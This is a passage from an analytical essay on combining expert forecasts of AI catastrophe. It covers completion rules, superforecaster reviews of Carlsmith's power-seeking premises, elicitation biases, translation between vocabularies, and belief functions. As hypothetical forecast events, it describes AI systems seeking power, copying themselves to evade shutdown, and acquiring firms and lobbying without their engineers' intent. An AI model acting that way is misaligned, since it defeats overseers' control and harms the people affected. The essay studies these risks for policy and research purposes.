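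So the smaller the listed risk, the more it matters what the list omits. An overlooked route to D worth one percentage point would raise the concerned expert's total from 20% to about 21%, and the sceptic's from 0.12% to about 1.12%, a ninefold increase. Zero is a much safer default for W in the concerned model than for M in the sceptical one. (Experiments on fault trees with missing branches, which the next section describes, test how well people notice such gaps.)

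The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this problem "completeness uncertainty." Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines the term as uncertainty from contributors to risk that a plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) doesn't account for. It distinguishes this from uncertainty about the numbers in the model and about which model to use.

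Some of these omissions are known. An operator may not have analysed earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, or may have skipped fires started by earthquakes because it believed they add little risk. Analysts may also leave out the effects of ageing equipment or how the organisation works because they disagree about how to model them. If a known omission matters to a decision, Drouin and colleagues say the operator should either add it to the model or do a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to check whether the omission could be significant. Neither option works for causes nobody has thought of, so for those they rely on other methods, such as safety margins.

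After the two experts compare models, they know that the sceptical one omits M. Suppose a regulator would tolerate a total risk of 1%. The sceptic's 0.12% leaves 0.88 percentage points for catastrophes through M. With the concerned expert's 50% as a pessimistic value for P(D|M), the regulator could ignore M only if P(M) were below 1.76%. The median sceptic in the 2023 study gave a 5% chance that developers would try to disable an expensive power-seeking system by 2030. That event is milder than M, but the 5% estimate makes 1.76% hard to defend as a pessimistic limit for P(M).

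M would fail the test, so the nuclear guidance would require the operator to add it to the model. Nuclear engineers can often do this with component tests and records from other plants. The modeller has only people's judgements of M, and the sceptic hasn't given hers.

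## Supplying the missing value

The modeller can either work out a probability for M from opinions the sceptic has already given or ask her for one. Both methods produce a completion, which is a set of probabilities for the absent variable that the modeller then uses as hers in the merged model.

### What an expert is already committed to

Sometimes an expert leaves out a probability that could have only one value. Pettigrew starts with a case like this, in which exactly one of X, Y and Z will happen. Expert 1 gives a probability for each, while expert 2 gives probabilities for only two of them.

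| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 60% | no answer |

A modeller who averages only the stated numbers gets 15%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 115% and rescale to 13.0%, 43.5% and 43.5%. But expert 2's two answers leave exactly 20% for Z, and including that value lowers Z to 35% in the linear pool. Geometric pooling has the same problem, giving Z 44.2% when the value is left blank and 33.3% when it is filled in. In both cases, Z gains several points only because expert 2 didn't state a value that follows from her other answers.

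Pettigrew's principle of extension invariance rules this out. If there is only one coherent way to extend each expert's stated probabilities to the full list of propositions, pooling the stated probabilities must give the same result as pooling the extended ones.

The principle also counts against one of the few earlier proposals for experts with different lists, the coherent approximation principle of Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi. Their method finds the coherent probabilities closest to all the stated ones, for instance by minimising the sum of the squared differences. In the example, it gives 11.25%, 46.25% and 42.5% if expert 2's implied 20% is left out of the table, but 15%, 50% and 35% if it is included. The first result is higher for Z because it takes in expert 1's 50% but not expert 2's 20%. Counting the 50% twice doesn't fix this, and Pettigrew proves that switching to another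 smooth measure of distance doesn't either.

He also argues from accuracy. Suppose experts are as likely to leave out an implied probability as to include it, whatever their opinions. Then a linear pool that respects extension invariance will have smaller squared errors on average than the coherent approximation.

All this helps when an expert's other estimates imply the missing value, but the sceptic's don't. Her 0.12% for D implies 99.88% for no catastrophe, but it is compatible with any P(M) from 0 to 100%. The modeller needs a further rule to get a number for M.

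### The least opinionated completion

Pettigrew's rule is to complete each expert's opinions in the least opinionated way and only then to pool them, by whatever method the modeller prefers. He measures how unopinionated a set of probabilities is by its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ P(state) × log P(state)

Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally probable. The modeller chooses the completion with the most entropy among those that fit the expert's stated probabilities and her evidence.

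The sceptic's model has four states, since M and D can each happen or not. Her total fixes P(D), and entropy is highest when the probabilities of D and not-D are each split evenly between M happening and not happening. So P(M) is 50% whether or not D happens, as in the earlier pooling example for a sceptic with no opinion.

The concerned expert gives M only 40%. The rule assigns the sceptic, who never mentioned misaligned power-seeking, a higher probability for it than the concerned expert's. With equal weights, the merged model gives M a probability of 45%.

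The completion with P(M) = 50% has an entropy of 1.01 bits (using base-2 logarithms). If the sceptic instead gave M a probability of 1%, independently of D, the entropy would be 0.09 bits. By this measure, being nearly sure that M won't happen is a strong opinion, and the rule goes this far because a modeller must not attribute strong opinions to people who haven't expressed them.

The rule works no better for the concerned expert, who has no probability for W and is therefore assigned 50%. The sceptic, the only one who estimated W, put it at 1.2%. The pooled figure is 25.6%, about twenty times her estimate.

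Pettigrew rejects a variant that chooses the completions to maximise the entropy of the final pool rather than of each expert's own opinion. In his example, one expert gives X 80%, another gives Y 80%, and neither gives any other probabilities. The variant gives X, Y and Z 40%, 40% and 20%. Completing each expert's opinion before pooling gives 45%, 45% and 10%, which he finds more sensible. The variant's result would be even odder in the AI example, where it would give the sceptic a P(M) of about 70% to offset the concerned expert's 40% and bring the pool as close to an even split as possible.

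Pettigrew's case for caution depends on what the pooled opinion is for. He has in mind groups that count as agents in their own right, such as a scientific paper's co-authors or a company facing a lawsuit. A lead author who fills gaps in a colleague's opinions has a duty to that colleague not to impute more than necessary, and a duty to readers, who will assume that any bold claim rests on somebody's expertise. In the legal case, he appeals to the courts' standard of the "reasonable person", who is prudent and cautious. He suspects that the same rule suits a plain summary of what individuals think, but leaves the argument for later work. Most pooled figures for AI risk are such summaries.

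It is doubtful that assigning the sceptic a 50% probability for M is fair to her. She would probably object, with some justification, because someone who believed M was 50% likely would accept an even bet on it. Having no opinion about M is different from thinking it as likely as not. A single probability can't express that difference, so any rule that must produce one will misrepresent her.

### Evidence, and how to divide the possibilities

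The natural reply is that the sceptic has relevant evidence. Pettigrew's rule already allows for this, since it considers only completions that respect the expert's evidence. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair must give heads 50%, even if she has no opinion about anything else. The sceptic has presumably read the news and knows things about software, companies and governments that make 50% too high for M.

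How much lower the value should be depends on the upper limit that the sceptic's evidence sets on P(M). Entropy rises as P(M) approaches 50%, so the rule gives the highest value still allowed. If her evidence rules out anything above 5%, the rule gives 5%, and if it rules out anything above 1%, the rule gives 1%. Whoever sets the limit therefore sets the answer. Without records to justify a particular limit, the modeller has to judge it, and the merged model then attributes the modeller's own number to the sceptic.

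An older objection to rules of this kind is that their results depend on how we divide the possibilities. In Pettigrew's framework, each state is a consistent way of assigning true or false to every proposition on the experts' combined lists. The sceptic's P(M) therefore depends on which distinctions the other expert happened to draw. The table shows her completion under three lists he might have used, assuming no evidence constrains it.

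| The concerned expert distinguishes | Sceptic's P(M) |
|---|---|
| M; no M | 50% |
| M by a single AI system; M by several systems; no M | 67% |
| M; attempts that people stop early; no attempts at all | 33% |

The sceptic's opinions and evidence are the same in every row. The third row's division is at least as natural as the first's to anyone who thinks about how power-seeking would begin, though one could defend the first as the natural one because M is the variable at issue. The worried side has thought about M the most, so it is also likely to have the most ways of dividing it up.

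Maximum entropy seems most useful here as a check on whether the missing value matters. It doesn't matter if the decision is the same whether the sceptic's P(M) is 50% or tiny. If the decision changes, the rule is a poor substitute for her view.

### Asking superforecasters about each premise

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, has done something close to asking. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its six premises. In September 2022, 21 of them answered, each working alone. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts. The questions then went onto a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another, some others joined in, and a final round of updates followed in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

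| By 2070, given the premises above | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planning systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact misaligned power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
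| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians are higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises and much lower on the last three. If we group the premises as in the small concerned model, with the first four standing for M, the superforecasters' P(M) is about 10%, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. The last two premises give them a P(D|M) of 2%, compared with his 38%. So when superforecasters were asked, their typical answer for M was far below 50% but not close to zero, and it was surprisingly close to Carlsmith's. Most of their disagreement with him is about what happens after M.

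Part of the disagreement may be philosophical rather than factual. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he regards this as largely a question of philosophy. A forecaster who thinks AI systems might make good successors can give this premise a low probability without doubting that they could take over.

The medians also obscure almost opposite views among individual forecasters. In the spreadsheet of first-round answers, the superforecaster listed as AI expert 6 gave premises that multiply to less than 0.1% for M and to 47.5% for catastrophe after M. This person nearly agrees with the concerned model about the danger but thinks M very unlikely. AI expert 1 gave M about 10%, but put disempowerment and catastrophe at 0.1% each, which makes the chance of catastrophe after M one in a million. Their overall figures were 0.04%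 and 0.000009% respectively, and no one could tell from those totals alone that AI expert 1 thought M a hundred times more likely than AI expert 6 did.

The table's last two rows raise a different worry, because the final medians multiply to 0.2% but the median overall answer was 1%. Good Judgment asked in its survey about one possible cause, the "multi-stage fallacy", in which a long chain of premises pushes the result down. A forecaster may forget that each premise assumes the earlier ones hold, or may hesitate to give any single premise a probability near 100%, and multiplying compounds these errors.

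But the gap isn't clear evidence of the fallacy, because the medians come from different people and their product may not be meaningful. In the first round the gap went the other way, with a product of 0.9% and a median overall answer of 0.3%. Individual answers are better evidence. AI expert 4's premises multiply to about 0.007%, but the expert's overall answer was 5%. AI expert 9's multiply to 0.4%, and the overall answer was 15%. These experts may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, or they may not have treated the premises as a chain. Either way, a modeller who took their conditional probabilities at face value would get a total that they reject.

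Elsewhere in the same project, superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%. The later deadline may account for the whole difference from 1%, but "the sceptics' probability" still depends on the wording of the question.

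Such answers may also have had little thought behind them. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, a participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament wrote that their subgroup had barely argued and that much less effort went into the estimates than people assume. The comment is about a different exercise, but all the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration came from that tournament. The Good Judgment reviewers at least had to read a long argument for M before putting a number on it. That argument included Carlsmith's own probabilities, so some reviewers may have started from his figures and adjusted.

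### Whether asking changes the answer

When an interviewer asks a sceptic about M, the question adds M to the list of factors the sceptic considers, and psychologists have found that the probabilities people give depend on which factors are on the list.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge why a car fails to start. One group of experienced mechanics received a fault tree with seven main branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group received the same tree with three branches removed.

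If mechanics had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved all those cases to "all other problems". To use invented numbers, if the first group attributes 40 cases to the three branches and 5 to everything else, the second group should put 45 under "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that both mechanics and college students were quite insensitive to the omissions. Splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important, but adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

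Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why the missing probability doesn't all reach the "all other" branch. People may fail to think of causes that aren't listed (availability). They may be unsure what belongs in which category (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). To isolate availability, Russo and Kolzow separately observed which causes people thought of on their own.

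For M, it matters which explanation is right. If the sceptic forgot about power-seeking, a reminder should improve her estimate. If she had already counted it under a broader heading, a reminder may lead her to count it twice. If she trusts the list's author, she may see M's inclusion in a questionnaire as a sign that experts take it seriously, and raise her estimate out of deference.

The car experiment differs from the AI case because the car has already failed to start, so a forgotten cause can only lose probability to other causes. The sceptic is estimating whether there will be a catastrophe at all, so any probability she fails to give M can go to "nothing happens". Leaving M out could therefore lower her total probability of catastrophe.

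Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain why listing causes can have the reverse effect. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking A into more specific possibilities (unpacking it) tends to increase its support, even though the event is the same. In the experiments, people judged a hypothesis more probable when the experimenter unpacked it and less probable when the experimenter unpacked the alternative.

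For example, suppose the sceptic assigns a support of 1.2 to "an AI-caused catastrophe" and 998.8 to "no catastrophe", so her probability for D is 0.12%. An interviewer now asks separately about misuse, misaligned systems and accidents, and she gives each 1 unit of support. Her probability for D rises to 3/1001.8, or 0.3%. If the interviewer then lists all the ways that people could prevent a catastrophe, and this doubles the support for "no catastrophe", her probability falls to about 0.15%, even though she has learned no new facts at any point.

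The fault-tree and support-theory experiments both show that people give higher estimates when prompted than when unprompted. Neither set identifies the correct number, so they don't establish whether unprompted estimates are too low or prompted ones too high. A garage could settle the question for cars by checking its repair records, but nobody can do the same for D.

A longer list of separate routes to D tends to raise the total, whereas a longer list of steps along one route, such as Carlsmith's premises, tends to lower it. These two effects could partly explain why real sceptics' answers don't move in a consistent direction. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' medians for three routes to extinction added up to about half their total for D. That comparison shows no sign of inflation from unpacking, but it wasn't a fair test because D also included catastrophes short of extinction.

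An interviewer can reduce the problem but not remove it. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by less when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask in how many of 10,000 such futures M would happen. The mechanics, however, were judging frequencies and still overlooked the missing branches. It would also help to ask for a total before and after the questions about M, and to unpack survival as thoroughly as catastrophe.

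### Learning of a new possibility

If the sceptic had never thought of M, it might be reasonable for her to change her total after the interview. Philosophers and economists disagree about what form that change should take.

In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks tomorrow will be either rainy or sunny and gives each 50%. Then it occurs to them that it might be misty, so they have to take some probability from the other two. According to the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who call their theory "reverse Bayesianism", the ratio between the old possibilities' probabilities should stay the same. If mist gets 20%, rain and sun get 40% each. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, and separately Anna Mahtani, deny that this holds in general, because becoming aware of one possibility can change the relative probabilities of the others. Realising that mist is possible might remind someone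 that the valley is damp, which would favour rain over sun.

The sceptic originally assigned 0.12% to a catastrophe through W and 99.88% to no catastrophe. If she decides that a catastrophe through M deserves 1%, the ratio rule reduces each of the other two probabilities by a hundredth of its value. Her total probability of catastrophe rises to about 1.12%, nearly the same as if she had added the 1% to her original 0.12%.

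The ratio rule leaves the choice of 1% entirely to her. It also prevents M from affecting her view of W, which seems wrong in this case. If she becomes worried about M because she has learned how little control developers have over their systems, she should probably also worry more that people could misuse those systems.

If M instead only divides up possibilities she had already allowed for, her total can stay at 0.12%. Her 99.88% may have covered every future without a catastrophe, including some in which AI systems seize power and lose it again. Completion by maximum entropy assumes this second situation, because it holds P(D) fixed while filling in P(M).

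Pettigrew anticipates the objection that people might change their old probabilities if they had to consider new propositions. He replies that extension invariance concerns what their present opinions commit them to, not what they would think in other circumstances. That is a good defence when summarising current opinion. But a funder who wants the best available estimate has less reason to hold the sceptic to a total she reached before hearing of M.

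### Three sceptics with the same total

Suppose she does keep her total at 0.12% and tells the modeller her probabilities for M and for D given M. For simplicity, suppose also that all her risk runs through M, so the two numbers multiply to 0.12%. The modeller then merges the models variable by variable, averaging the two experts' values for P(M) and for P(D|M) separately and multiplying the results. This is an obvious way to fill in a merged causal diagram because each arrow gets its own number. The concerned expert's values are 40% for P(M) and 50% for P(D|M) throughout.

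| The sceptic thinks M is | Her P(M) | Her P(D\|M) | Average P(M) | Average P(D\|M) | Merged P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare but always fatal | 0.12% | 100% | 20.1% | 75.0% | 15.0% |
| Fairly likely but almost harmless | 40% | 0.3% | 40.0% | 25.2% | 10.1% |
| Unlikely, and unlikely to be fatal | 3.46% | 3.46% | 21.7% | 26.7% | 5.8% |

The merged risk in the first row is more than two and a half times the merged risk in the last row, though both sceptics give D the same probability. Averaging the totals directly would give 10.06% in every row.

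The difference arises because the average of two products isn't the product of two averages. If the experts' values for M are m₁ and m₂, and their values for D given M are d₁ and d₂, then

merged P(D) = average of the totals − (m₁ − m₂)(d₁ − d₂)/4

When the concerned expert is higher on both variables, the last term is positive and the merged risk is below the average. When he is higher on one and lower on the other, the merged risk is above the average. When the experts agree on either variable, as they do about M in the second row, the term is zero. Across all the completions that keep the sceptic's total at 0.12%, the merged risk ranges from 5.8% to 17.5%, and it is highest when the sceptic is certain that M will happen.

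Averaging by variable gives equal weight to the four combinations of either expert's P(M) with either expert's P(D|M). In the first row, one of these combines the concerned expert's 40% for M with the sceptic's 100% for catastrophe after M. The resulting 40% risk is twice what the concerned expert believes, and it accounts for most of the 15.0%.

The mixed combinations may deserve some weight, because whether AI systems will seek power and whether people could recover are different questions, and one expert could well be right about the first while the other is right about the second. The direct average gives these combinations no weight because it assumes that one expert is right about everything. But a modeller who wants to include them needs the sceptic's actual numbers, and can't substitute just any numbers that produce the sceptic's total.

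The Good Judgment medians give a rough idea of how real answers would affect the result. They are about 10% for M and 2% for D given M, which is closer to the last row than the first. Averaging each variable with the concerned model's value gives a risk of 6.6%. The alignment grant, which halves P(M), would then reduce the risk by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points if the sceptic thought M very rare but always fatal.

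## Treating the models as having no common vocabulary

Supplying a number for M assumes that the sceptic could have an opinion about M as the concerned expert understands it, which she may deny. If an interviewer asked her for the probability of misaligned power-seeking, she might reply that the phrase matches nothing in her account of the coming century, and that any number she gave would answer a different question.

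### How far apart the vocabularies could be

She might mean only that she uses different words. Perhaps her notes have a heading for "runaway software", meaning programs that keep money, accounts or computing capacity after their owners try to take them back. If she would apply this heading to nearly everything the concerned expert calls M, the modeller only needs to translate between the two terms. The two models then share a variable, and the methods for merging them apply as before.

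She might instead mean that no dictionary is possible, although both models predict things that both experts can observe. Perhaps her model is about companies and governments, and attributes an AI system's actions to whoever runs it. Some cases of M would then count as fraud, some as negligence and some as war. Each of those categories would also include cases in which no AI system sought power, so no combination of them covers exactly the cases of M. But she can still forecast whether a developer will lose control of its servers for a week, or whether humanity will survive until 2100.

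Her most radical claim would be that "misaligned power-seeking" has no definite meaning for anyone. She may regard a system's "objectives" as a figure of speech, so that there is often no fact about whether the system sought power or just produced outputs that left it with more power. This sceptic left M out because she considers it ill-defined.

### Incommensurability and Davidson's objection

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of theories that resist translation in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He borrowed the word "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn thought scientists on opposite sides of a revolution lack a common measure in a similar way. They work on different problems, disagree about what would solve them, and use the same words with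 different meanings. In Newton's physics "mass" is always conserved, while in Einstein's it can turn into energy. Kuhn later narrowed the claim to small clusters of terms that people have to learn together. He also accepted that someone can learn both vocabularies without being able to translate one into the other.

"Power-seeking" plausibly belongs to such a cluster, along with "objective", "misaligned" and "intended". Carlsmith attributes misaligned behaviour to a problem with a system's objectives, so a sceptic who rejects his notion of an objective can't accept the rest of his vocabulary unchanged.

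The philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea of untranslatable schemes in a 1974 essay, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He argued that we can't interpret a speaker without assuming that most of their beliefs are true by our own standards, because otherwise we couldn't work out what their words mean. People can therefore disagree only if they already agree about much else. If we couldn't make sense of someone's view, we would have no grounds for saying that it conflicted with ours. Davidson also noticed that Kuhn described the science of earlier periods perfectly well in modern language.

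The two camps share some vocabulary. They agree about what computers, pathogens and human extinction are, which is why 20% and 0.12% look like conflicting answers to the same question. If the camps had nothing in common, a merged model would have no conflict to resolve.

Partial failures of translation are more of a problem for the modeller. Davidson thought that when someone speaks as we do except in a few places, no evidence can force us to decide whether her beliefs or her concepts differ from ours. If the sceptic watches an AI system buy computing power against instructions and says "that isn't power-seeking", she may have a different opinion of the system or may use the word differently. A modeller who enters a low P(M) for her has assumed that she has a different opinion.

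### Banning the word

We can at least find out how much of the dispute depends on the word. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if the parties disagree about what some expression means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were. Cohnitz (2020) says the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

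Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed expression and ask the parties to state their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence they still dispute for non-verbal reasons, and that disagreement was part of the original argument, the dispute isn't wholly verbal.

With "power-seeking" banned, the experts could discuss whether an AI system will copy itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control and keep running there for a month after the developer tries to shut it down. The 2023 collaboration asked a similar question about replication, resources and deactivation, and the median answer was 25% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group. The two groups also disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about D, whose definition doesn't use the banned word, so a large disagreement remains without it.

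However, the concerned expert and the sceptic may classify the same events differently. For example, a company might tell an AI system to make a port as profitable as possible. Within a few years, and with the directors' approval, the system has bought the neighbouring ports and successfully lobbied for the regulator to be abolished. The concerned expert calls this misaligned power-seeking because the engineers who trained the system never intended it, while the sceptic calls it a monopoly because the directors approved each step. Even if they agreed about every transaction, a modeller who added their two categories together would count the case twice.

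Chalmers notes that verbal questions can still have serious consequences, as when a court must decide whether an act counts as murder. If a law required developers to report "power-seeking", someone would have to decide whether the port qualified.

The test also weakens the claim that M is meaningless. Even if the sceptic rejects all talk of a machine's aims, she can still understand a question about servers and shutdown orders. She can put a probability on the event it describes, and the merged model can include that event. But the event isn't quite M, because an ordinary software fault could also keep a system running after a shutdown order. The experts may also disagree about the replacement words, for example about what counts as the developer's control. They can ban those words in turn, though Chalmers thinks some disputes end in concepts too basic to restate.

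### When one expert's variable must contain the other's

Banning words is slow, and it only tests the restatements that somebody thinks of. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation in advance. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model uses a latent variable, something unobserved, to explain two observables, X₁ and X₂. The theorem involves three conditions:

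(a) Agreement: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.

(b) Mediation: in each model, once someone knows the value of the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

(c) Redundancy: someone could work out the value of Alice's latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both (b) and (c) is a "natural latent". One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and for someone who already knows it, the details of one portion provide almost no information about the other.

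Wentworth and Lorell prove that if (a) and (b) hold, Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it can be determined from either observable alone, so it is part of that connection and Bob's variable must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice can be sure of a translation in those cases only if each observable on its own determines her variable.

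The result also holds approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always reveals whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

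This might work for tendencies that testers can measure in existing AI systems. Suppose they split a large set of tests in half, and each half gives the same estimate of how often a system takes resources that its task doesn't require. If the halves are otherwise unrelated, that rate is roughly a natural latent. A sceptic who predicts the same results must be using some variable from which the rate can be calculated, even if she doesn't call it power-seeking.

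It doesn't work for M, because the two groups don't make the same predictions. Suppose that large-scale power-seeking would leave unmistakable traces both in bank records and in the logs of computing centres. Redundancy would hold, but M would then happen exactly when the traces appeared. Anyone who agreed with the concerned expert about the traces would therefore already have, in effect, a P(M) of 40%. The guarantee applies only to experts who already agree about P(M), and the 2023 forecasts suggest that these two groups don't.

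Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other observables, so two people who agreed about the traces could still disagree about D. For example, a concerned expert and a sceptic might both expect power-seeking, but the sceptic might trust people to contain it.

The approximate version has a further weakness for rare events. A yes-or-no variable with a probability below about 1.6% has less than 0.12 bits of uncertainty, so a guarantee to within 0.12 bits would hold even if Bob's variable revealed nothing about it. The sceptic's model may still be translatable, because she may happen to use a variable that contains M, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that she does.

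### Reporting results without a merged model

Without a translation, the experts can still forecast any event that both models describe, such as D. They can also forecast D on the assumption that a particular policy goes ahead. The funder's choice between alignment research and laboratory controls doesn't require a merged model, because each expert can work out the effect of both grants in their own model and report only the totals. The table shows the earlier alignment grant alongside a new laboratory grant that halves P(W).

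| P(D) with | Concerned | Sceptical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither grant | 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% |
| Alignment research | 10% | 0.12% | 5.06% |
| Laboratory controls | 20% | 0.06% | 10.03% |

The funder gets this comparison without asking either expert about the other's variable. The funder would still need a merged model for questions that neither expert can answer alone, such as what to do if AI systems seize power and people release a lethal technology in the same year.

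The funder could also leave out the average. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, points out that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought. It suggests that it may be better to examine how each judgement affects the result than to combine them. In the table, keeping the judgements separate shows that the experts rank the grants in opposite orders, which the average hides.

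A range is shorter but less informative. "Between 0.12% and 20%" covers both experts, but one more participant can widen it greatly. Including Claire's 0.0000001% would lower the bottom by a factor of about a million. A range may also not help in choosing a grant, since alignment research is the better grant at one end and laboratory controls are better at the other.

### Keith's case against combining experts

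Some analysts think separate results should be the normal response to deep disagreement. Keith (1996) argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that difficulty in combining opinions should be a "warning flag" that sends analysts to a different kind of policy analysis instead of a better formula. He was writing about climate change, where he argued that too much of the research amounted to preparing tools for a "benevolent world dictator" to weigh costs against benefits. That requires a single model running from emissions to damages, and the model requires a single expert opinion at each step. No such dictator exists, and the framing encourages analysts to omit important features of the problem, such as how much it varies from place to place.

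The same argument applies to a single P(D) for all of humanity. People who use such estimates have much narrower choices, such as the funder's choice between two grants. *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) describes Keith's alternatives, which include scenarios that mark out the limits of a problem and strategies that work tolerably under many assumptions and can change as evidence arrives. The funder might split the money, or pay first for tests that would show which expert is closer to the truth.

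Keith's position is more persuasive when experts belong to rival schools than when they have read the same instrument slightly differently. Averaging gives a theory more influence the more adherents it has, and Ha-Duong objects that scientists should judge a theory on its merits. The balance between concerned and sceptical participants in a study may just reflect whom the organisers invited.

One reply is that policymakers combine opinions anyway. Ha-Duong warns that policymakers given conflicting results tend to concentrate on whichever suits their interests. A decision can also imply an unstated weighting. If the two grants cost the same and the funder wants the larger average reduction in risk, choosing laboratory controls makes sense only if the concerned expert gets less than about 0.6% of the weight. The funder may have good reasons for such a small weight, but others can question it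 more easily if it is written down.

Keith could accept this for a funder with one decision to make and still object to publishing the weighted average as an estimate for everyone else. That seems logically right to me, but it leaves open whether another way of combining the models could preserve the disagreement.

### Belief functions

Belief functions offer one such form. A probability function divides one unit of belief among the possible states of the world. A belief function can also assign some of that unit to sets of states. In the version in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013), belief assigned to a set supports that set but none of its smaller subsets. A sceptic with no view of M could therefore assign all her belief to "M or not M", whereas the maximum-entropy completion gives her a P(M) of 50%.

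*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI catastrophe. It replaces a single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I).

Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). "Belief" in a star is C, or 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. "Plausibility" is C + I, or 4/6, because four sides could have one. Lohn uses C/(C + N) for probability, which is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides already seen.

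Very different triplets can give the same probability. Both (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) give 25%, but the first describes someone who claims to know all the relevant facts and the second someone who claims to know almost none. Lohn uses this to reinterpret the 2023 collaboration, in which the groups' starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
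|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

On these numbers, the two groups have the same belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much they don't know.

### Merging the two triplets

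Lohn doesn't merge this pair, but he explains how to merge others with Dempster's rule. The rule multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. A product counts towards catastrophe if both parts support it, or if one supports it and the other is ignorance:

0.0005 × 0.0005 + 0.0005 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00075

The same method gives about 0.50 against catastrophe, and the product of the two ignorance terms is 0.499. The remaining 0.00025 is conflict, the weight on combinations where one group is certain of catastrophe and the other is certain of safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which makes almost no difference here. The merged belief is about 0.00075, or 0.075%, and the merged plausibility is about 0.50.

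The concerned group would probably reject this pair. Their triplet is almost entirely ignorance, so it barely moves the combined result from the sceptics' starting point. Lohn's formula turns that result into a probability of 0.15%, compared with the concerned group's 25%. Many of them would also deny that their case for catastrophe amounts to only 0.05%. Lohn doubts that the groups' beliefs are equal, and presents this only as a mathematical possibility. He expects the concerned group to have a high C and the sceptics a high N, based on the reasons participants gave.

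The sceptics have less formal reason to complain, since their plausibility has hardly changed. But someone who put the risk at one in a thousand may be surprised to see it reported as 50% plausible. That figure comes from the example's assumption that sceptics consider themselves half ignorant, which they were not asked about. The next table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. Each row uses Dempster's rule to merge a possible reading of the same two answers, 25% and 0.1%.

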